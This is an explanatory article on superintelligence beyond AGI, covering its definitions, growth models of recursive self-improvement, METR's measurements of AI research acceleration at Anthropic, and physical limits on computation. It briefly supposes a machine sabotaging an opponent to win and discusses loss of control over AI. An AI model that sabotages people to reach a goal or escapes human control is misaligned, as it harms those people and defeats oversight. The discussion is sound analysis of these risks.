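# Superintelligence beyond AGI: why its harms and benefits are hard to bound, and who would gain

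## What superintelligence is and what it would mean to bound it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual field, from mathematics and engineering to strategy and persuasion. It would come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and researchers disagree about whether anyone will soon.

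Three claims recur in the debate about superintelligence: that it could do harm or good on a very large scale, that nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on either, and that the benefits might go mainly to the people and companies who build it.

### The definitions

The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, and a much-quoted definition of it to the 1960s. The British mathematician Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. He defined this as a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine the last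 invention that people would ever need to make.

Good attached a condition to that last remark, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations often drop this condition. The version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* stops at "need ever make", while Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include the condition in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about newer predicted dates.

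Most people now use the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. "Intellect" is broader than Good's "machine" and can include organisations or enhanced brains. A petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence development halted, describes AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, said they planned to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, so the wording may come to matter legally.

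*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, roughly specifies how many people the machine has to beat and how long those people get, which none of these wordings settles. It defines an AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it has to do so in about a year or less on virtually any problem that people care about. That amounts to a few hundred thousand expert-years of work.

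The imaginary experts can use only the technology of 2010. Without this limit, the standard of "better than humans" would keep rising, because people with better tools are more capable. A large enough group of humans could even match superintelligence on any task by first inventing superintelligence and then giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues also considered a higher bar, under which a system counts as superintelligent only if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set that bar aside, partly because it could lead people to conclude, wrongly, that humans would be superfluous. Someone would still have to direct the system towards output that humans find worthwhile.

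AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't meet DeepMind's standard because each is superhuman in only one domain. An AI that matched human experts in every field without surpassing them would fall somewhere between AGI and ASI. Current models already beat people on many tasks but fail at others, so the first AGI will probably be uneven too.

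### Speed, collective and quality

Bostrom divided superintelligence into forms according to what makes the system better than a person.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example, which Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes from the book, is a whole brain emulation: a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain would. At ten thousand times normal speed it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation would watch it fall for several hours. (A one-metre fall takes a little under half a second, so an hour and a quarter is nearer the mark.)

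A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's condition that their joint performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. Companies and academic fields are weak versions, and a strong version might be a research organisation staffed by millions of cooperating AI systems. This form works best on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and many tasks can't. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one. Large organisations also react slowly as organisations. When someone steals chewing gum from a shop, the employee at the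 door responds at human speed, but the company may have taken months to work out the procedures that employee follows.

EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". The usual example is the gap between humans and other animals. A dog with a thousand extra years would still not follow a proof in geometry, and people might be just as unable to follow the reasoning of a quality superintelligence. This form of superintelligence is also the hardest to measure. Multiplying speed or the number of workers by ten has a clear meaning, but *Superintelligence 5* points out that it isn't obvious what multiplying the quality of thought by ten would involve.

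Bostrom distinguished the "direct reach" of each form of superintelligence, meaning the tasks it can do itself, from its "indirect reach", which includes whatever it could build. The forms differ in direct reach but may well have the same indirect reach, because a fast mind or a large collective could set about designing a mind of higher quality. This makes limits harder to set, because even if fast human-like thought could never solve some problem, it might create something that could.

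Genewein and colleagues list properties of digital systems that biology cannot match and that grow with computing power. These properties are a reason to expect that machines could reach superintelligence even though people haven't.

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds; acting at high bandwidth through suitable sensors and machines |
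| Internal processing speed | More thinking per hour, through faster steps or more of them in parallel |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more in view at once; today's systems have already memorised large parts of the internet |
| Substrate independence | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while running, or spreading across several |
| Lossless replication | Copying the program together with everything it has learned; pausing, backing up and restarting copies |
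| Sharing of experience | Passing what one copy learns to the others, sometimes directly as adjustments to their parameters |

Copying is perhaps the strangest item for a human reader. A hospital that wants a second surgeon has to wait for someone to go through medical school, while the owner of a digital surgeon would need only another computer to run a copy.

Some considerations point the other way. Genewein and colleagues note that analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. They also report an argument by N. Lawrence that humans think well partly because their narrow communication channel forces them to compress the world into deep abstractions, which a machine with a wide channel might never form. Training on human writing seems to pass on some of those abstractions, but it is unclear whether it passes on enough. Sharing experience also has limits,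 because a recording of what another agent did can leave out the information a learner needs to work out what caused what.

### Capability, effect and likelihood

All of this concerns capability, meaning how well a system would do at cognitive tasks. People arguing about superintelligence tend to move from capability to effect (how much the system could change in the world) and then to likelihood (how probable a given outcome is), but each step needs its own support.

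Tic-tac-toe shows that a limit on how well a machine can perform a task does not necessarily limit its effects. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* grades machine performance in a domain from subhuman to optimal, where doing better is impossible. Tic-tac-toe has such a ceiling because two players who make no mistakes always draw, so even the most capable machine cannot beat a careful human under the rules. But Arbital's *Superintelligent*, a longer copy of the same entry, adds that in a real-world game, a machine with a strong preference for winning might sabotage the other player. The proof that perfect play ends in a draw covers only moves on the board, so it does not rule out sabotage.

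Effect can also fall well short of capability. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that human brain power is arguably the main factor limiting the pace of civilisation, since every invention and theory has come from a human mind. If so, far more brain power should mean far faster change. But according to *Superintelligence 6*, the next guide in the reading-group series, the writer Kevin Kelly thinks faster thinking would not speed up progress all that much, because slower processes would soon hold it back.

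Bostrom and Kelly could both be right up to a point. Brain power may be the tightest constraint on progress today, but if it were loosened, the pace would depend on some other bottleneck, such as a clinical trial, that better thinking does not speed up. The effect of superintelligence depends on how much progress is possible before that happens, which neither argument establishes. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open possibility that AGI will turn out to be a "normal technology", a phrase they take from Narayanan and Kapoor. Its effects would then be profound but no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, and they would arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

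Likelihood also depends on whether anyone builds the system, who controls it, what it pursues and what others do to stop it. Two estimates that CBS News reported in September 2026 show how much the wording matters. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. The MIT professor Max Tegmark put the chance of losing control of AI within a few decades at "way above 50%" if the world allows an unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots. These figures don't contradict each other, because they concern different events over different periods, and Tegmark's assumes an unfettered race. Both are estimates of likelihood, not capability. Someone could believe that a superintelligence would be able to kill everybody and still rate the danger as small because she expects nobody to build one.

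### What a bound would be

An upper bound is a justified claim that some quantity cannot exceed some value. To be useful, it must specify the quantity, the period and the assumptions, and be tight enough to matter. AI cannot kill more people than are alive, but that bound on deaths is trivial because it allows for everyone dying, which is the outcome Hubinger was talking about. A useful bound would fall well below the trivial one. Examples would be a demonstration that no engineered pathogen could kill more than a certain share of the population, or that no amount of clever research could add more than ten years to life expectancy by 2050.

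Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to characterise superintelligence. One is to extrapolate from trends in present systems, though actual superintelligence may look nothing like the extrapolation. The other is to work down from the theoretical limit of machine intelligence. The Legg-Hutter score, named after the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, rates an agent by the reward it can expect to collect across all computable environments. Simpler environments count for more, because each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight. An idealised agent called AIXI, which considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and plans accordingly, achieves the highest possible score by construction, which proves that capability in this sense has a ceiling.

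The ceiling that AIXI sets on intelligence doesn't help much in bounding a superintelligence's harms and benefits. AIXI is incomputable, so real machines can only approximate it. The ceiling also applies to an average over every computable task, and most of those tasks have nothing to do with human life. There is no known way to convert the score into deaths or cures. Genewein and colleagues also list physical and mathematical limits, but by their own account these do not easily show whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing.

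Having no useful bound is different from predicting an extreme, as a forecast of computing power shows. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: hardware that gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment that grows 2.5 times, and algorithms that become three times as efficient. The product is roughly tenfold a year, or a factor of ten billion over a decade. Without the growth in investment, it is about fourfold a year, or a factor of a million over a decade. The assumption about investment therefore changes the ten-year result by a factor of ten thousand. A careful forecaster who is unsure about investment has to give a very wide range, but may still think the top of it unlikely.

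Being unable to rule out an extreme outcome doesn't make it probable, but it also isn't a reason to dismiss the outcome just because nobody has shown that it is likely. It does mean that a single best guess can be a poor guide to action, as Genewein and colleagues say of mean and median forecasts when growth compounds. Unlikely outcomes can still matter to a plan, which is why an engineer designs a dam for a flood that she doesn't expect to see.

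### What the three claims need

The claim that superintelligence "could do enormous harm or good" can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that nobody can rule out the possibility, which follows from the lack of a bound and adds nothing to it. The stronger reading is that someone has identified a route from capability to the outcome, through a weapon, a medicine or an institution, and has checked the steps. Only the stronger reading gives a reason to worry or hope that goes beyond ignorance.

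The claim about who gains depends on Good's forgotten condition that the machine can be kept under control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that even companies that managed to control superintelligence would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history", as CBS News quotes him. His worry assumes that the machine obeys somebody. If it obeys nobody, its builders have no special control over what it produces. A catastrophe caused by loss of control is therefore largely an alternative to a few companies capturing the gains, and evidence that makes one more likely may make the other less likely.

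No superintelligence exists to examine, so all the evidence is indirect. Researchers can calculate from hardware speeds and growth rates how much thinking a digital system might do, and they can prove that certain feats are impossible for any system. Machines that already far outplay people in a single field show how far performance on a task can exceed the human best. Tests of current AI and records of its use at work give some idea of how capability produces practical effects and where it fails to. Historical cases, such as past epidemics and medical advances, suggest the size of possible harms and benefits, though the people involved had only human-level intelligence. Economic models and market data are evidence about who collects the income from a new technology. Surveys of informed people's expectations are the most direct evidence on likelihood but also the hardest to check, because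 the only people with a track record of forecasting superintelligence are those who, like Good, named a date that has passed.

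## What speed, copying and self-improvement add up to

Many claims about the power of a superintelligence come from multiplying quantities that researchers can measure or estimate now, such as processor speeds, the cost of running a copy and the growth rate of AI research. The results are estimates of how much thinking a digital system might do, and they range from "a few times faster than people" to "infinite by a certain date", depending on the inputs.

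### Speed ratios

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the components of brains and computers. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs through about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, while a computer can send them optically at the speed of light.

Comparing outputs gives a much smaller ratio. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries about ten bits of information per second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for people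 playing video games and solving Rubik's cubes, even though the senses take in roughly a billion bits a second.

A language model writes in tokens, which are word fragments of about four characters. Commercial models commonly write on the order of a hundred tokens a second, and some run several times faster on specialised chips. A hundred tokens is about 400 characters, or 400 bits if we count one bit per character as we did for the typist, so the model writes about forty times as fast as she types.

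The gap between forty and ten million exists because a single processor cycle does very little. A large model needs many billions of arithmetic operations to write one token. The brain, by contrast, has about 86 billion neurons working at once, and each typically combines signals from thousands of others before it fires.

The factor of forty doesn't measure the ratio of useful work either. Suppose a mathematician spends a year, or 2,000 working hours, on a proof that fills a thousand words. She produces less than a thousandth of a bit per second, and typing faster would not have helped her. A model can write a thousand words in about fifteen seconds, but they are useless if the proof is wrong. Comparing useful work requires timing the person and the machine on the same job, done to the same standard. Genewein and colleagues cite a closer case, in which AI translated a 500,000-line program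 into another programming language in under two weeks. Even there, the ratio depends on how long a human team would have needed for an equally good translation.

### The part that isn't thinking

Suppose, though, that a machine really did think a hundred times as fast as the people on some project. The project as a whole would speed up by less, because part of it consists of things like growing cells, pouring concrete or waiting for a patient to recover. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the corresponding point about computer programs in 1967, and people now write his law as

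S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that goes on thinking, s is the factor by which thinking speeds up, and S is the speed-up of the whole project. The term 1 − p is the time that stays as it was, and p/s is what remains of the thinking.

A ten-year project with eight years of thinking and two of experiments has p = 0.80. At s = 100, the thinking takes 29 days, but the experiments still take two years, so the project is finished about 4.8 times as fast. If thinking had filled 99% of the time, the same machine would have finished it about 50 times as fast.

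| Share that is thinking (p) | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 99.0 |

However large s becomes, S can't exceed 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.80, a machine that thinks ten thousand times as fast as people is hardly better than one that thinks a hundred times as fast, so it makes no practical difference whether the true speed ratio is a hundred or ten million. The value of p matters much more, since the limit on S is 5 if p is 0.80 and 100 if p is 0.99.

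Nobody knows p well, even for AI research, where the companies could in principle look it up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the estimates available to outsiders. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. By another, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. But these are shares of computing power and money, and Amdahl's law needs shares of time. Two of the co-authors had tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

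There is also a fair objection to using the formula this way, which is that p isn't fixed. A fast enough thinker might design one decisive experiment where people would have run ten, or run the ten side by side, or replace some of them with simulations. All of these shorten the part of the project that Amdahl's law treats as untouchable. So 1/(1 − p) is a ceiling on doing the project in the old way, and how much a superintelligence could save by reorganising it is a separate unknown. (For a trial that has to follow patients for five years, presumably not much.)

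### Copies

The other obvious way to use a digital mind is to run many copies of it. At Genewein and colleagues' rate of tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power, every AI instance running today could become more instances than there are people after ten years. If investment stops growing, the rate falls to fourfold, but a job that costs a billion dollars of computing now would still fall to about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under a thousand in ten. These figures apply only to today's systems. More capable ones may each need far more computing power, and Genewein and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders in computer security could use up much of the saving by running more AI against each other.

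A million researchers do less than a million times as much research as one. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* with a standard equation from the economist Charles Jones, in which L researchers produce output proportional to L^λ. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and it falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating. Jones called this the stepping-on-toes effect. If λ is 0.5, a million copies of an AI get as much done as a thousand would if they lost nothing to duplication or coordination. If λ is 0.25, the equivalent is about 32.

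It's hard to estimate λ for AI copies from human data. Copies of one model probably tend to have the same ideas, which would increase duplication, but they can also pass on what they learn faster than people can, which would reduce it. Both the copies and their experiments need chips. If more research labour is of little use without more experiments, as Cunningham and colleagues think possible, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't get far by using them all to run AI researchers, because none would be left for experiments.

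### Growth through self-improvement

So far the machine has stayed the same while people ran it faster or ran more of it. Good's intelligence explosion depends on the machine's work producing a better machine. Ord writes the simplest version of this as

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is some measure of the AI's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r sets how much a better system helps. When A doubles, the rate of improvement goes up by a factor of 2^r.

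If r is below 1, doubling A increases the rate by less than a factor of two, so growth is slower than exponential. If r is 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A passes every finite value before some fixed date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. The table shows A for three values of r, starting from A = 1 with k = 1.

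| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no finite value |

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. People who use such models mostly think that r above 1 could describe real progress for a time, and that something would end this period before the date when capability becomes infinite in the model.

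To derive r, suppose that AI systems can already do research as well as people, and let A be their computational efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Extra researchers help according to λ, the exponent for copies, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find, at a rate that Jones's equation expresses with another exponent, β (beta). Combining the two effects gives r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems. Ord says that this describes an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of labour, and that nobody has yet modelled a true explosion in intelligence.

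### Generation time

The equation above treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately began producing the next one. In practice, developers use the current system to work out improvements, build the next system, and then put that one to work. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time. It might be seconds for an AI that rewrites its surrounding software, months for a new training method, and decades for a successor to today's chip-making machines.

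If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, there is no singularity, however much each generation adds, because only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. A singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord's example is Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which AI researchers double computing speed in two years, then think twice as fast and double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

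If no doubling can take less than a month, because manufacturing the chips takes time, then the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. There is no longer a singularity, but growth still reaches about 4,000 times a year. This is why Ord doesn't treat his result as reassuring. He thinks that in the most likely explosion, growth keeps accelerating while AI shortens the generation time, becomes fast exponential growth once the generation time stops falling, and finally levels off. Even a tenfold speed-up that didn't change the shape of the curve would fit a decade of progress into each year.

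### Why a few years of data can't settle it

Ord shows that researchers can't predict what will happen by measuring r over the next couple of years, unless they assume that the equation keeps its form. Whether growth has a singularity depends on the relationship between A and dA/dt at every level of A. The value of r could be 1.2 over the observed range and drop to 0.8 just beyond it, or be 0.8 at first and later rise to 1.2. Ord still counts a measured value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 as some evidence against.

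The height of the ceiling is just as hard to estimate from early growth. The usual equation for growth that levels off is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is the current level and K is the ceiling. When the ceiling is a hundred times the current level, the growth rate is 1% lower than it would be without a ceiling. When it is a thousand times the current level, the rate is 0.1% lower. Nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to tell these apart, so a period of smooth exponential growth is compatible with any ceiling at least a hundred times higher than the level of today's systems.

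Growth can also stall far from any general limit. Cunningham and colleagues imagine that training a model has two necessary stages, each using half the compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress will look spectacular for a while, but even if that stage eventually needs no compute, the total will only have halved. (This is Amdahl's law again, with p = 0.5.) They call the result a "growth spurt", and expect such spurts because AI will probably help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with work that takes many, such as inventing a new architecture.

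### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and that its defenders have given far too little evidence for such an unusual assumption. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth (r above 1) "a strong assumption".

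Thorstad's best-documented reason is that ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, according to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The reply is that AI would supply the extra researchers. In the equation for r, harder ideas mean a large β, and growth fades only if β exceeds λ. Cunningham and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. They take AI algorithms to have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort also tripled, so efficiency has grown in step with effort. If effort in turn grew in step with efficiency, as in the version of the model where AI does all the research, λ and β would be about equal and r would be about 1, the borderline. Other estimates of the efficiency gain in their survey range from 2.5 times a year, for one stage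 of training at the largest scale, to ten times for the whole process. Those put the ratio of λ to β between 0.8 and 2.1. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but the data don't show that they get harder fast enough to make growth fade.

He also objects that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources that go into it. In chess and Go, repeated doublings of computing power have produced roughly equal steps in playing strength. Ord's discussion of measurement partly answers this objection. Playing strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of winning. The same progress in computer chess is therefore linear in Elo and exponential in odds, and there's no obvious fact about which scale measures "intelligence". This reply is limited, though, because some outcomes have a natural scale.

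In weather forecasting, for example, if each extra day of useful forecast needs several times as much computing power as the last, changing the units of measurement does not reduce the computing power needed for the extra day.

Thorstad's remaining objections are bottlenecks, which limit the overall speed-up as in Amdahl's law, and physical ceilings. Defenders of an intelligence explosion can concede both and reply that the acceleration doesn't have to last very long. How long depends on what they are claiming. Thorstad argues against the claim that a machine would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Getting from AGI to superintelligence as DeepMind defines it might take a much smaller gain, and a tenfold speed-up that then stopped would still be a large event. His argument is strong against confident predictions of an explosion, but it doesn't set an upper bound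 on a short one.

### What the measurements show so far

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research, so some of these quantities can be measured. Anthropic keeps an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models "lead". According to Anthropic's own post, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, a figure that *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. The index measures a share of the work, not a speed-up. Even if the whole 26% had taken no time, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times. Anthropic separately reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI.

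Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating without growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests into one number. In their model, the feedback sustains itself if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. One point is the gap between two successive Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

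To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from early 2025, when studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of that time, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, which falls short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so an average over two years may understate the latest value. They would also need to know how much computing power the companies use to run AI researchers, and no public figure exists.

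Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. At 9% a point, their model implies that each 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI better, which leads to roughly a further 0.6% improvement, then a further 0.35%, and so on. Including the original 1%, the total is about 2.4%. So if people and chips keep contributing as before, progress could settle at more than twice its old pace rather than accelerating indefinitely.

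The newest measurement, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is similar. It appeared on 5 November, after staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their best estimate was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup.

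Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a blog summary of the assessment, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes every developer's models. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times. METR's central estimate therefore doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling, although the upper part of its range does.

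METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

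Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. If that figure and the 1.9-fold pace of research were both right, Amdahl's law would imply that AI was speeding up only about half of the research process. If the true productivity gain were threefold, the share would be about 70%. Experience with such surveys makes the lower productivity figure seem more believable. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

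METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This would be the most important finding for the value of p if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as the commentator thezvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The acceleration is also much clearer in unreleased models than in public ones, which outsiders can test. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a road map, and he promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

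Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which would help show how far the loop can still shorten. The closest public information comes from METR's assessment, as reported by The Indian Express. Anthropic finished training three internal models, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. The generation time may be longer than these gaps of a month or two, because training runs can overlap and a model finished in October may draw little on the one finished in September.

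## Limits set by physics, mathematics and unpredictability

However short the generation time gets, AI still has to run on physical hardware and obey mathematics. Laws of physics and proved theorems apply to any machine, whoever or whatever designs it, whereas measured growth rates can change. Only these laws and theorems can therefore set strict upper bounds on a superintelligence. How useful those bounds are depends on how far they lie above current capabilities.

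### Distance, energy and matter

No signal travels faster than light. In one cycle of a processor that runs at two billion cycles a second, light covers 15 centimetres, so a wider computer can't get a signal from one side to the other before the next cycle begins. Between opposite points on the Earth's surface, a signal needs at least 67 milliseconds. A person would hardly notice the delay, but to a mind running ten thousand times as fast as a brain it would seem like eleven minutes. A very fast mind spread across the planet would work more like a group of people exchanging letters than like one thinker. (It could avoid this by staying in one building.)

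Energy is a tighter constraint. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a computer using the same power at that temperature could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

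Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, use this to calculate a limit on chip efficiency. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one loses 8 bits, which they round up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³, leaving room for a roughly three-millionfold improvement.

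They put a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations, which is about 10¹⁵ a second over thirty years (about a billion seconds). A 20-watt computer at the Landauer limit could do 7 × 10²⁰ a second, about 700,000 times as many. The estimate for the brain is rough, but it would have to be several hundred thousand times too low for the brain to be at the physical limit.

Even the Landauer limit can in principle be avoided, because it applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could use less energy. The limit is also lower at lower temperatures, but refrigerating a computer on Earth doesn't help, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the computer saves.

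Physics also limits how fast matter can process information and how much it can hold. Bremermann's limit on processing speed, which comes from dividing a system's total energy by Planck's constant, is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram. At the efficiency that Davidson and colleagues give, a one-kilowatt AI chip processes very roughly 10¹⁷ bits a second. The Bekenstein bound is the most information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. For a kilogram of matter in a sphere of ten centimetres' radius, it is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, some 10²⁸ times as much as a 30-terabyte disk drive stores. Both limits are too high to constrain any machine that people know how to design.

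### How far software and chips could improve

Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought express the distance to the limits in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software. Making algorithms ten times more efficient counts the same as using ten times as many chips.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹³ times (range 10⁹ to 10¹⁷) | Training can become far more efficient than human learning |
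| Chips, current type | About 200 times | An estimate by the research group Epoch AI |
| Chips near the Landauer limit | About 10⁶ times in total | Ten erased bits per operation, and no reversible computing |
| Chip production on Earth | About 10⁵ times | AI uses 100 times its present share of electricity, and solar power captures 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now |
| Chip production in space | A further 10⁹ times | Solar collectors capture all the energy that the sun emits |

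Without the space-based collectors, the product is about 10²⁴. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, AI would use that up in 24 years. If AI's energy use grew in step with investment, at 2.5 times a year, the room for more energy production on Earth would run out in about 13 years.

More than half of the 24 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) come from software, where the estimate is weakest. Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹ operations to train, 100,000 times their figure for a human lifetime. Matching human learning would therefore save five orders of magnitude if a computation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in a brain. They add four to twelve more because people spend little of their time on focused study, the material they learn from could be much better, and evolution is a blind search that had to work within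 biological constraints. These are good reasons to think that brains are not optimal learners, but they don't show how far from optimal brains are. Davidson and colleagues call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

They also set aside human constraints such as regulation, and say that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches a physical limit. The estimates therefore concern how much progress is physically possible, not how much will happen. They are still relevant to growth models whose curves head for infinity. Ord notes that such a curve could describe a very large range of capabilities well if the real plateau is many orders of magnitude above the starting point. If Davidson and colleagues are even roughly right, physical limits won't flatten the curve early.

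### Problems that outgrow any computer

Some problems get harder so fast as they grow that extra computing power hardly helps. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition, called a clause, specifies a value for each of three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value.

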